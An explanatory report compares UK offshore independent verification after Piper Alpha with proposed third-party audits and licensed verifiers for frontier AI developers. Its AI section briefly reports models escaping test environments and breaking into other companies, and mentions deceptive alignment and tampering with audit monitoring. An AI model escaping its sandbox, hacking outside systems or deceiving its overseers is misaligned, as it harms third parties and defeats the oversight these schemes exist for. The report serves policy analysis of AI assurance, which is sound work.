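# UK offshore independent verification as a model for AI assurance

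## What does UK offshore law require of an independent verifier, and why?

Each company that runs an oil or gas installation in UK waters must by law engage an "independent and competent person", usually a specialist firm, to examine the equipment that prevents a major accident or limits the harm from one. This duty of independent verification dates from 1996, but the reasons for it go back to the Piper Alpha disaster. Some proposals for outside checks on AI developers draw on the experience of high-hazard industries such as offshore oil and gas.

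The disaster at Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform north-east of Aberdeen, killed 167 men in July 1988. On the evening of 6 July, the crew restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance team had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. About twenty minutes later, the heat burst a pipe carrying gas from a neighbouring platform, and that gas fed a much larger fire.

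Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He wanted the company that created the hazards to work out how to control them, and then persuade a regulator that it had done so. A company does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made safety cases compulsory. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had to accept each one before the installation could operate.

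*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* is a guide to a later version of these rules, written by the regulator, HSE, for its inspectors. It leaves the decision to accept a safety case to their expert judgement and cautions that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors judge the argument from the information in the safety case. They do not check at that stage whether the valves and pumps it describes exist and work, so someone else has to inspect them.

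### The rules from 1996 to 2026

The Offshore Installations and Wells (Design and Construction, etc.) Regulations 1996 added verification to the 1992 safety case rules, in place of a system in which approved bodies certified installations as fit for use. New safety case regulations replaced the 1992 rules in 2005 and kept verification.

The next change followed the April 2010 blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killed eleven workers and released oil into the sea for almost three months. The European Union responded with Directive 2013/30/EU on offshore safety. The UK, then a member state, implemented it mainly through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), in force since 19 July 2015.

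The 2015 rules added environmental harm to a scheme that had dealt with danger to people. The industry's term "safety-critical elements" became "safety and environmental-critical elements". The government also widened the regulator. According to HSE's *Offshore oil and gas*, HSE and the Secretary of State now act jointly as the "competent authority" for oil and gas, under the name Offshore Major Accident Regulator. Estuaries and other internal waters stayed under the 2005 rules.

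The latest consolidated text dates from 6 April 2026. According to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*, the amendments of that date extend the existing offshore requirements to those two industries. The amendment notes in the consolidated regulations show that the drafters widened definitions such as "production installation" and left the wording of the verification duties unchanged, so duties written for oil and gas now also bind the operator of a carbon storage platform. The core verification duty has been amended only once, at the end of 2020, when post-Brexit product safety regulations replaced the item on the documents a verifier examines.

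### What the verifier examines

Almost everything in the scheme depends on the definition of a critical element. The 2015 Regulations define it as any part of an installation or its plant, "including computer programmes", whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or which has a purpose of preventing a major accident or limiting its effect. A pipe full of high-pressure gas meets the first condition. A fire-water pump does no harm while idle, but it meets the second condition because it is there to limit the effect of a fire.

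A major accident is broadly an event that kills or seriously injures people or has significant potential to do so. Fires, explosions, loss of control of a well, releases of dangerous substances and major structural damage count on that basis, as do certain diving accidents. Any other work accident counts if it kills or seriously injures five or more people. A major environmental incident counts only if it results from one of these events other than a diving accident. The law treats a normally unattended installation as if people were aboard, so that events there are not excluded merely because nobody was present.

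The scheme also covers "specified plant", meaning certain fire, gas-detection and emergency equipment that other regulations require and that is not already on the critical list. Wells have a parallel scheme, in which a "well examiner" takes the verifier's place.

The duty holder is the company that must arrange all this. It is the operator of a production installation, or the owner of any other kind of installation, such as a mobile drilling rig.

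### Who may be a verifier

Regulation 2 sets a two-part legal test of independence. First, verifiers may not examine anything for which they are or have ever been responsible, or where their objectivity may be compromised. An engineer who designed a platform's sprinkler system cannot later verify it, even after moving to another firm. Second, to ensure objectivity, the verifier must be "sufficiently independent" of any management system that has, or has had, responsibility for the thing being examined. Deciding what counts as sufficient requires judgement.

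Neither part mentions payment. The duty holder chooses the verifier and in practice pays it, and under the regulations this does not in itself disqualify the verifier.

The rules do not require the verifier to be a separate company. The EU directive allows part of the operator's or owner's own organisation to do the verification, provided that the people relying on the checked statements neither control nor influence that part. The British wording is less explicit. Regulation 16, on management audits, expressly allows the duty holder to use its own employee as auditor, while the definition of a verifier neither expressly allows nor bans this. An in-house unit could therefore qualify, but only if it sat well outside the management line that designs, runs and maintains the equipment, and if none of its people had worked on what they were checking. A small operating company would find this hard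 to arrange.

A verifier must have enough technical ability to carry out its functions under the particular scheme. A firm must also have enough qualified, experienced and independent staff. The duty holder must write down the principles it uses to choose a verifier, and describe its selection criteria to the regulator as part of the safety case. The regulations create no licence or public register of verifiers.

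### How the scheme works

Under regulation 9, the duty holder must first make a written record of its critical elements and specified plant and invite the verifier to comment. It must also have a verification scheme, the written plan for examining everything in that record throughout the installation's life. Either the verifier draws up the scheme, or the duty holder does in consultation with the verifier. If the verifier objects to the contents of the record or the scheme, the duty holder must note the objection, which is called a reservation.

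For a production installation, all of this must happen before the design is complete. The owner of a drilling rig must do it before moving the rig into British waters to work there. The early deadline matters because the verifier may never examine an item missing from the list, and because moving a valve on a drawing costs far less than moving one at sea.

The scheme must ensure that critical elements are suitable and remain in good repair and condition. Suitability depends largely on design, such as whether a pump would deliver enough water for the fire described in the safety case. Condition concerns whether the pump still delivers that much water fifteen years later.

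To answer such questions, the verifier examines the equipment and tests it where appropriate, reads the designs, specifications and certificates, and inspects work in progress. It then reports what it examined, what it found and what remedial action it recommends. The duty holder must take "appropriate action", which may differ from what the verifier proposed, and record what it did. If the duty holder fails to keep to the scheme, the verifier reports that to the duty holder too.

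The 2015 Regulations leave test intervals to each scheme. Schedule 4 requires the scheme to set the nature and frequency of examination, and to include arrangements for keeping records and for reporting findings to "an appropriate level" of the duty holder's management. Regulation 10 gives verifiers some protection by requiring the duty holder to arrange for them to receive information and to give them suitable authority to do the job. The duty holder must also keep the scheme under review, and keep it in effect for as long as the installation exists.

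The duty holder must also go back to the verifier for further comment on any material change to the safety case or to certain other notifications, such as the one sent at the design stage. The regulator can ask for the outcome.

The regulator otherwise learns of the verifier's views largely through the duty holder. Regulation 17 requires the operator of a production installation to send a statement with its safety case, at least six months before operation begins unless the regulator allows less. The operator must state, "after considering any reports or reservations of the verifier", that the record of critical elements and the scheme for maintaining them are or will be suitable. Owners of other installations make the same statement under regulation 18. The verifier does not sign the statement, and an operator could declare its record suitable while a reservation about it remained unresolved,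 as long as the operator had considered the reservation. The reservation would still be on file, because the duty holder must keep notes of reservations and the verifier's reports at an address in Great Britain that it has given to the regulator.

### One valve, from hazard to repair

A gas riser is the pipe that brings gas up to a platform from a pipeline on the seabed. The pipeline may hold many kilometres of compressed gas. If a leak on the platform catches fire, that gas will keep feeding the fire, as it did on Piper Alpha, unless something shuts it off. An emergency shutdown valve on the riser does this. Because the valve exists to limit the effect of a major accident, it goes on the list of critical elements, along with the control software that closes it.

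The duty holder next writes a performance standard for the valve, a testable statement of what it must do. All the figures here are illustrative. The valve must close fully within 15 seconds of the signal and, once closed, let through no more than 1 kilogram of gas a minute.

The duty holder's technicians test the valve every six months. They send the signal to close it and time the closure, then vent the pipework on the platform side and measure how fast the pressure rises again. By the ideal gas law, a rise of 2 bar over ten minutes in 3 cubic metres of pipework at about 10°C means that roughly 4 kilograms of methane have leaked past the valve, or 0.4 kilograms a minute. The valve closes in 11 seconds and passes on both closure time and leakage.

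Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018), from a UK offshore safety body, describes assurance as the work duty holders themselves do to confirm that their critical elements are and remain suitable. The verifier checks that process but does not have to repeat every test.

Under the scheme in this case, the verifier reads all the test records and witnesses one test a year. Its engineer goes offshore and sees that the technicians open and shut the valve a couple of times before each timed run, which frees anything that has stuck. This step is not in the records, and it would not happen in an emergency. The engineer asks for a timed closure of a valve that nobody has touched for months, and it takes 22 seconds. The leak rate is still acceptable, but the valve closed too slowly to meet its standard.

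The verifier's report describes the test and its result, and recommends overhauling the mechanism that drives the valve, testing it again, and timing the first closure from now on. The duty holder decides what happens to production in the meantime. If continuing would significantly increase the risk of a major accident, regulation 29 requires the duty holder to reduce that risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending production if necessary, and to notify the regulator within 24 hours of taking such measures.

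A maintenance crew then strips the mechanism and replaces a worn seal. The verifier's engineer cannot do this work, because HSE tells its inspectors that the same person may not carry out both an examination and the resulting repair. On the retest, the valve closes from rest in 12 seconds. The duty holder records the repair and rewrites its test procedure. The new procedure may well matter more than the new seal, because the old way of testing could have hidden the same fault in every other shutdown valve on the platform.

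If the duty holder had wanted to relax the standard to 25 seconds instead, it would have had to involve the verifier again, because any revision of the scheme requires this. The verifier could then have recorded a reservation. If the relaxation amounted to a material change to the safety case, it would also have needed the regulator's acceptance before taking effect.

### Who answers for what

The verifier could not have shut the platform down at any point in this sequence. It reports to the duty holder, and the regulations give it no veto over the design, the safety case or the decision to keep producing.

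HSE said that under the 2005 rules the verifier "has no duties" and the operator or owner must run an effective scheme. Inspectors may look into what a verifier did as part of inspecting the duty holder's arrangements. HSE's statement still fits the current regulations. Regulations 9 and 10 place the obligations on the duty holder, and the verifier's tasks are the means by which the duty holder meets them. HSE's official guidance, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), known as L154, gives licensees, operators, owners and well operators as examples of those with duties, but not verifiers.

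This reflects Cullen's approach, which put responsibility on the company that creates the risk. If a verifier's approval could settle the matter, the duty holder would have an excuse to stop thinking about the risk. But a verifier whom the duty holder ignores has little formal recourse. It can report the failure to that same duty holder, but the verification provisions do not oblige it to tell the regulator. The 2015 Regulations do refer to a confidential channel, run by the regulator, for safety concerns "from any source", which a worried engineer at a verification firm could use.

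The power to stop an installation belongs to the regulator. It can bar operation if it considers the measures in a safety case insufficient, and it can suspend a safety case if the duty holder fails to make acceptable revisions that the regulator has ordered. HSE also lists verification failings that call for enforcement action in their own right, including an incomplete list of critical elements, critical elements in poor condition, a scheme that nobody has put into effect, missing records, and verifiers who lack competence or independence. Even when the verifier is the one who falls short, HSE acts against the duty holder that engaged them. Breach of the regulations is a crime, punishable by up to two years' imprisonment and a fine.

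A verifier can still face criminal liability. Under regulation 14, a duty holder charged with breaking the verification rules has a defence if it proves both that the offence was due to the act or default of another person who was not its employee, and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence itself. If a verification firm had signed off the riser valve without attending the test, and the duty holder had chosen and supervised the firm with care, the duty holder could escape conviction. Regulation 14 would still treat the duty holder as having committed the offence, but only so that prosecutors could charge the firm under section 36 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The firm could then face conviction for a breach it caused, even though it had no verification duties of its own. A duty holder that used its own employees as verifiers could not rely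 on this defence when they made the mistake.

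## Has independent verification made offshore installations safer?

Verification replaced an older system of outside checks called certification, which began in 1971. In 1965 the gas drilling rig Sea Gem had collapsed and sunk in the southern North Sea, killing 13 men. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes certification as modelled on ship classification, in which private societies survey vessels. The Department of Energy, then the offshore regulator, appointed six "certifying authorities" to assess whether installations were and remained fit for use. Each duty holder chose and paid one of these authorities, and the Department audited all six.

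Certification did not always work well. Designers at first applied methods from the Gulf of Mexico to the much rougher North Sea, and too many structures cracked from metal fatigue. The Department had to issue guidance to fill the gaps. Even with guidance and audits in place, one floating rig operated without the leak detection meant to reveal cracks in its main structural members, because the duty holder had not understood why the rig's designers recommended it.

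After Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen recommended running certification alongside safety cases at first and letting the regulator decide the future of certification. HSE consulted the industry and chose verification instead. According to Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, the legal requirement for a certificate of fitness ended on 30 June 1996. Some installations could keep their certificates for two more years, but all installations needed a verification scheme by 30 June 1998.

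The government used to vouch for the competence of the certifying authorities. Under verification, the duty holder became responsible for this, and it still chooses and pays the checker. The checkers are largely the same firms. By 2017, mergers and competition had reduced the main verifiers to four, all former certifying authorities. Accreditation still provides some outside scrutiny of these firms. For instance, Bureau Veritas' *Offshore operations Q and A* advertises the firm's status under the UK's national accreditation service as a "Type A" inspection body, the class for inspectors independent of the parties involved.

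HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, which the consultancy BOMEL produced in 2005, set out to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of the certification system, had it continued after 1996. BOMEL could not find enough cost data for a meaningful calculation or separate the effects of verification from those of other changes, so it interviewed stakeholders and compared the two systems based on their opinions. The interviews led to recommendations for improving verification but could not provide an estimate of how many accidents it had prevented.

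### The condition of safety equipment

If verification works, critical elements should be in good condition. HSE checked their condition between 2004 and 2007 in an inspection campaign called Key Programme 3. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut maintenance, and two men had died in 2002 as a direct result of equipment failure. Powell (2008), then head of HSE's Offshore Division, reports in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that inspectors covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders, about 40% of the platforms in UK waters.

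HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* explains how inspectors scored each installation. Teams of three, usually two technical specialists and a general inspector, rated each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance. A committee then read the reports and gave each installation one overall colour per topic. This made the results fairly consistent, although they depended partly on what duty holders told the inspectors.

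Nearly 60% of installations fell short on the physical state of their plant, according to the trade publication Offshore Technology. Powell names three particular worries: the ventilation and the doors of the temporary refuge, where the crew shelters during an emergency, and the deluge system, which sprays water over a fire. All three had been issues at Piper Alpha. Many performance standards were also too general to measure, and acceptance criteria were often missing. For example, a verifier has little basis for reporting that a valve closes too slowly if the standard doesn't specify how fast it must close.

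When the inspections began, every installation had been required to have a verification scheme for about six years, but verification had not been enough to keep the equipment in good order. According to Richardson and Bowker's *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, HSE concluded that verification was not delivering the benefits stakeholders expected. But Key Programme 3 had no unverified installations for comparison, so it could not show how much worse the equipment might have been without verifiers.

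All the installations were under the same verification law, so the differences between them are informative. Powell found wide variation even within single companies. Mobile drilling rigs did better overall than fixed platforms, though inspectors visited only ten rigs, and the rigs' refuges and deluge systems had the same faults as the platforms'. He suggests several reasons, including simpler machinery, resale value, regular classification surveys and extensive audits by the oil companies that hire the rigs. Unlike verifiers, who cannot stop a rig from working, these companies can refuse to hire one that is badly kept.

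Conditions then improved quickly. Oil & Gas IQ's *Asset integrity management in today's UK industry* reports that, by the industry's own figures, compliance on the state of plant rose from 40% to over 70% in two years. Operating companies supplied the information with support from verifiers, and a specialist cross-checked it. A separate HSE review, requested by the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, also found good progress, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). The legal duty of verification did not change in those two years, so more of the credit probably belongs to the regulator, which had begun publishing poor results and coming back to check.

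Verifiers were still finding some of the same faults a decade later. Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues, in *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers*, sampled verification records from 2015 to 2019 for 20 crewed installations belonging to eight duty holders. Verifiers had made 163 recommendations about ventilation, 132 about deluge systems and 42 about refuge doors. Apart from 28 about fire pumps, the deluge recommendations fell into nine recurring categories, including missing test data, postponed maintenance and blocked nozzles, a fault that had also affected about half the deluge nozzles in one module on Piper Alpha.

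These numbers can't be read as failure rates, because a diligent verifier writes more recommendations than a careless one, and verifiers witnessed ventilation tests every year but some deluge tests only every three years. The records do show that verifiers were finding real faults, and that duty holders dealt with them one at a time while similar faults kept appearing. Only one deluge recommendation reached the highest of the three levels of seriousness. Nawaz and colleagues suggest that verifiers should combine repeated findings into a single finding with a high seriousness rating, which would direct attention to the maintenance system responsible for the blocked nozzles.

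More recent official figures give only indirect evidence about verification. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025) summarises HSE's results for 2024. Across 102 installations, inspectors gave 477 topic scores, of which 30% were poor or worse. They recorded 616 breaches, most often in maintenance, and issued 21 improvement notices and two prohibition notices. Moore's summary does not separate verification from other topics, although HSE has a dedicated inspection guide for critical elements and their verification. The consultancy Salus Technical notes in *Leading Change in Safety* that the yearly total of breaches is public but the details are not. It had to make a freedom of information request to obtain 147 inspection letters from 2019.

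The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change 'unsuitable' North Sea platform design* (2026) reports that 95.3 kilograms of gas escaped on Shell's Penguins production vessel in April 2025, less than three months after it started up. HSE inspectors afterwards identified "unsuitable plant design", and someone had warned Shell of a design flaw more than six years before the release. The warning could have come from the verifier, a contractor or Shell's own engineers. The weak point was the duty holder's response if the verifier gave the warning, or the verifier's examination of the design if the verifier had accepted it.

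### What gets in verifiers' way

Potter and Holroyd, who both worked for HSE, describe a pilot project that inspected verification directly. They looked for what they call "line of sight", an unbroken connection from each possible accident, through the safety case and the critical elements, to the tests that the duty holder and verifier carry out. A team of HSE specialists read an installation's documents and picked two or three potentially disastrous events that seemed poorly controlled. Inspectors then asked the verifier and the duty holder open-ended questions onshore, and followed up offshore.

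They concluded that verifiers do not always have an up-to-date line of sight. A verifier without one can test everything on the list of critical elements and still not notice that something is missing from it. They illustrate the danger with Interocean 2, a rig that sank under tow at around the time of Piper Alpha. Its stability assessment covered a standard accident, the sort of damage a colliding ship would cause, but not the kind this rig was prone to. The towline was lost, cargo shifted on the deck and sheared off vents, and water got into a very large central space.

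Potter and Holroyd do not say how many installations the pilot covered or how many verifiers fell short. The team also deliberately looked for weak spots, so its findings cannot show how common the problem is. For the same reason, their statement that the method consistently reduced risk is hard to assess.

Nawaz and colleagues questioned 30 verifiers. All but one said that duty holders had no influence over what they inspected or reported, and most said that cost and time did not affect their surveys. This is some reassurance about a system in which the client pays, but verifiers have an incentive to say they are independent. Lloyd's Register, which sells verification, also funded the study and employed three of its five authors.

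Their less flattering answers are more persuasive. Twenty-two of the 30 disagreed that verification firms use a comprehensive method to review performance standards, and the study found that the firms rely heavily on experience instead. Duty holders seldom involved the verifiers in risk assessments or accident investigations, which would help explain the missing line of sight. The verifiers had least confidence in duty holders' internal checks and in the assessment of maintenance systems. The study's proposed remedies include wider use of V-Connect, Lloyd's Register's own verification software. Lloyd's Register promotes the study in *Making offshore safer* (2021), where it concedes that the regime is "still reactive".

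Richardson and Bowker, consultants at Atkins who draft performance standards for duty holders, saw related problems. An operational standard should set out how the crew will confirm that equipment still performs as designed, but some companies had kept using unaltered design-stage standards during operation, in at least one case for several years. In other cases the verifier's activities had no connection with the performance standard.

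In response to HSE's criticism, a group that Step Change in Safety set up in 2010 wrote a guide to assurance and verification. The guide recommends that each standard cover what an element must do, how much of the time it must be available, how likely it is to work on demand, whether it would survive the accident, and which other elements it depends on. Richardson and Bowker call the guidance excellent, but their experience spans the years before and after it, and they do not measure whether practice improved.

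### Accidents and the Macondo claim

No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in UK waters since 1988. This cannot be credited to verification alone, because much else changed at about the same time. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE, and safety cases became compulsory. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) lists further regulations from 1995 and 1996 on management, fire and explosion, emergency response and pipelines. These reforms applied across the industry, so there is no comparable group of installations without them. Nawaz and colleagues date the period without a major accident from 1992, four years before verification began.

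Disasters are also too rare for their absence to prove much. The UK industry had one on Piper Alpha's scale in its first 25 years. If such disasters happened at random, once every 25 years on average, there would be about a one in three chance (e^(−28/25)) of none between mid-1998 and 2026, even if safety had not improved.

Gas and oil leaks are more frequent and so provide more evidence, but they also point to a limit of verification. Offshore Engineer (2018) reports that Hynds, an HSE official, said attention to equipment had reduced minor and significant leaks but not major ones. Investigators had traced several major leaks to start-up procedures, including one leak involving a wrongly fitted valve. Hynds said third parties verified hardware but not the way people operated it. The industry has since done better on major leaks. *Health & Safety*, published by the offshore trade association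 OEUK, reports a fifth consecutive year without one in its review of 2024.

The industry's trade association, then called Oil and Gas UK, made a stronger claim. According to Potter and Holroyd, it told Parliament in 2010 that verification made an event like the Macondo blowout less likely in UK waters. This is plausible, because Macondo's blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed, and on a British rig a verifier would have examined it as a critical element. But the crew had also misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed, and checking hardware does not prevent that kind of mistake.

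The European Union found the idea convincing enough to require verification across its waters. Britain already required it, and duty holders and inspectors told HSE's official review that the 2015 rules resulting from the EU requirement had brought "minimal improvements" over the 2005 rules. Most respondents still considered safety cases the most effective way to control major accident risks. Oil and Gas UK may have been right about Macondo, but by the time it made the claim, BOMEL had already tried and failed to isolate any effect of verification, and HSE had found more than half of the installations it inspected in poor physical condition.

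## What outside checks on AI developers' safeguards have been proposed?

No published AI proposal appears to name the offshore verifier as its model, but several resemble it. How closely they do depends on five things: what the checker examines, what standard it applies, who chooses and pays it, who receives its findings, and who must act on them. In the offshore regime, the duty holder chooses and pays the checker, receives the findings, and must act on them.

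The proposals concern "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their safeguards are measures that stop a model from causing serious harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, limits on who may use the model, or an isolated environment for testing it.

### Checking the developer's argument and promises

An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024), borrows the safety case. It suggests that a developer write one before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and that an independent third party review it. A developer might argue, for example, that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus because a filter blocks requests for such help, and offer the results of attempts to get round the filter as evidence. The reviewer would look for gaps in the argument, such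 as customers who use the model without the filter.

The reviewer judges whether the argument and evidence show that the system is safe enough for its intended setting. The paper covers both voluntary use and government regulation, so the reviewer's client could be the developer or a regulator, and either could be the one who must act on the review. The reviewer's job is closer to that of the HSE inspectors who assess offshore safety cases than to that of the offshore verifier.

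Specialists in safety assurance have since criticised how AI researchers use the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds "significant limitations" in AI research that borrows from their field. It reworks existing sketches into a new example covering dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

A narrower proposal is to check whether a developer is following its own safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) proposes that an outside party assess this. According to the paper, such reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The paper leaves much of the design open, including who does the review and how much the company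 publishes.

Such a review takes the framework as given, so a company that promised little could pass easily. If its promises were vague, the reviewer would have nothing to measure, as happened offshore with vague performance standards.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine the company as well as its models. An auditor could correctly find that a filter works perfectly on the public product and still misjudge the danger. Staff may use an internal version without the filter, the developer may loosen it a week after the audit, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the filter.

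The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the law sets few substantive standards, since it generally requires companies only to have some kind of safety policy.

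The board and relevant executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary was fair. The full report would include any reservations the auditor had, while an offshore verifier's reservations stay in the duty holder's files. The company would have to fix the problems. The auditor could not stop a release, but its assurance would lapse if the company changed the system significantly.

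Deeper audits can establish more, and the paper divides audit depth into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels can be illustrated with a developer's claim that its filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

An **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit of one system takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query the model much as a customer would, but can also switch its safety filters on and off and read the reasoning it writes out before answering. They could report that the filters stopped the attacks they tried, but would have to take the company's word that it runs the same filters for every customer. Such an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The paper counts the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

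**AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Over several months, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff and read the records of release decisions. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They could discover that the company had reported only its best test results for the filter, or had skipped its own release procedure. They assume that the company is not deceiving them and that their sample is typical, so they could miss a hidden model. An audit might cost $1 million or more. The verifier in the riser valve example works roughly this way.

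At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring would probably reveal if someone turned off the filter for a group of customers. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports, and someone other than the company must pay the auditor. A very sophisticated deceiver might still tamper with the monitoring tools the auditors depend on.

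At AAL-4 (very high assurance), auditors assume the company is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams inspect data centres at short notice, check the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Assurance this strong might one day support an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They estimate that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, but stress that this estimate is rough. They think that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

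The paper's backers have an interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that the funders of AVERI, Brundage's institute, include Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business.

### Licensing the verifiers

Fathom favours checks by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the government. The government would set safety outcomes, and IVOs would compete to verify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the underlying idea of "regulatory markets".

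The case for IVOs became more concrete in the summer of 2026. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points to failures of isolated test environments. OpenAI's models had escaped from one and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its own models had broken into three companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The public learned of these incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them. An outside verifier might have noticed the contractor's mistake, but only if it had examined the test environment itself at the right time.

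Advocates disagree somewhat about what an IVO would do. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says an IVO must examine the models with its own tools. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, calls this an "independent crash test" and contrasts it with auditing a company's promises. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield instead propose that IVOs judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Testing the models could reveal a weak filter that a review of the framework would miss, though the review might show that nobody was responsible for fixing it.

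In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law. According to Fathom, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would license IVOs and set the outcomes. An IVO that found a breach or an imminent threat would have to tell the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the developer or penalise it. The offshore verifier has no such duty to report its client to the authorities.

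AI companies have made their own proposals. According to Fathom, OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditors without a licensing system, limit CAISI to setting the audit method, and give the government an advisory role. Anthropic's June framework went further than the congressional draft by letting the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

Anthropic's later draft bill set a high bar for the government to block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the government could do so only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have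 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release.

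The table sets the main designs beside the offshore scheme.

| Scheme | What the checker examines | Standard | Who chooses and pays | Who receives findings | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore verification | Critical elements, including software | Suitability and good condition, through performance standards | Duty holder | Duty holder | Duty holder |
| Safety case review (Buhl and colleagues) | The developer's argument and evidence | Safe enough in the intended setting | Developer, or as a regulator decides | Whoever makes the decision | Developer or regulator |
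| Compliance review | Whether the company follows its safety framework | The framework itself | Left open | Company; publication left open | Company |
| Frontier AI audit (Brundage and colleagues) | Models, security and management across the company | Company policies, law and best practice | Usually the company now; another payer at AAL-3 | Board and executives, sometimes regulators; summary for the public | Company |
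| Licensed IVO (June 2026 draft) | Models' catastrophic risks | Outcomes set by CAISI | Typically the developer | Attorneys general, for breaches and imminent threats | Developer; attorneys general can go to court |
| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act draft) | Models before release or internal use | Government safety standards | Government chooses | Government | Developer; Commerce Secretary can block release |

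### Who should choose and pay

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises most proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) for letting the companies being checked choose and pay their verifiers, as the offshore scheme does. This gives IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Competition between IVOs, which Fathom regards as a strength, could make this worse, because they would be competing to please the companies they check.

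Financial auditing offers a precedent for conflicts of interest in outside checks. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. AI assessors may be more exposed to such conflicts than a large accounting firm was. According to Tech Policy Press, many are small enough to depend on the companies they assess, and some of their experts may hold shares in those companies from earlier jobs.

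The institute's alternative is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for a disaster out of its own capital has a reason to find out whether the safeguards work before it sells a policy. In a separate post, the Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for it. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fireproofed house, so it has more reason to encourage fireproofing.

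Supporters of licensed verifiers do not seem to have answered the institute directly, but their proposals contain several responses. One is the licence itself. A verifier that could lose its licence for leniency would have more to fear than losing a client, provided the regulator rechecked enough of its work to catch the leniency. Fathom criticises OpenAI's version because it lacks licensed evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They admit that the American body's inspections still find too much box-ticking.

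Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but too weak, because an auditor can be paid for a harsh report and still lose the next contract. They call for progress by the end of 2026 towards other funding sources, such as insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but do not choose between them. Fathom says Anthropic's June framework also includes pooled funding.

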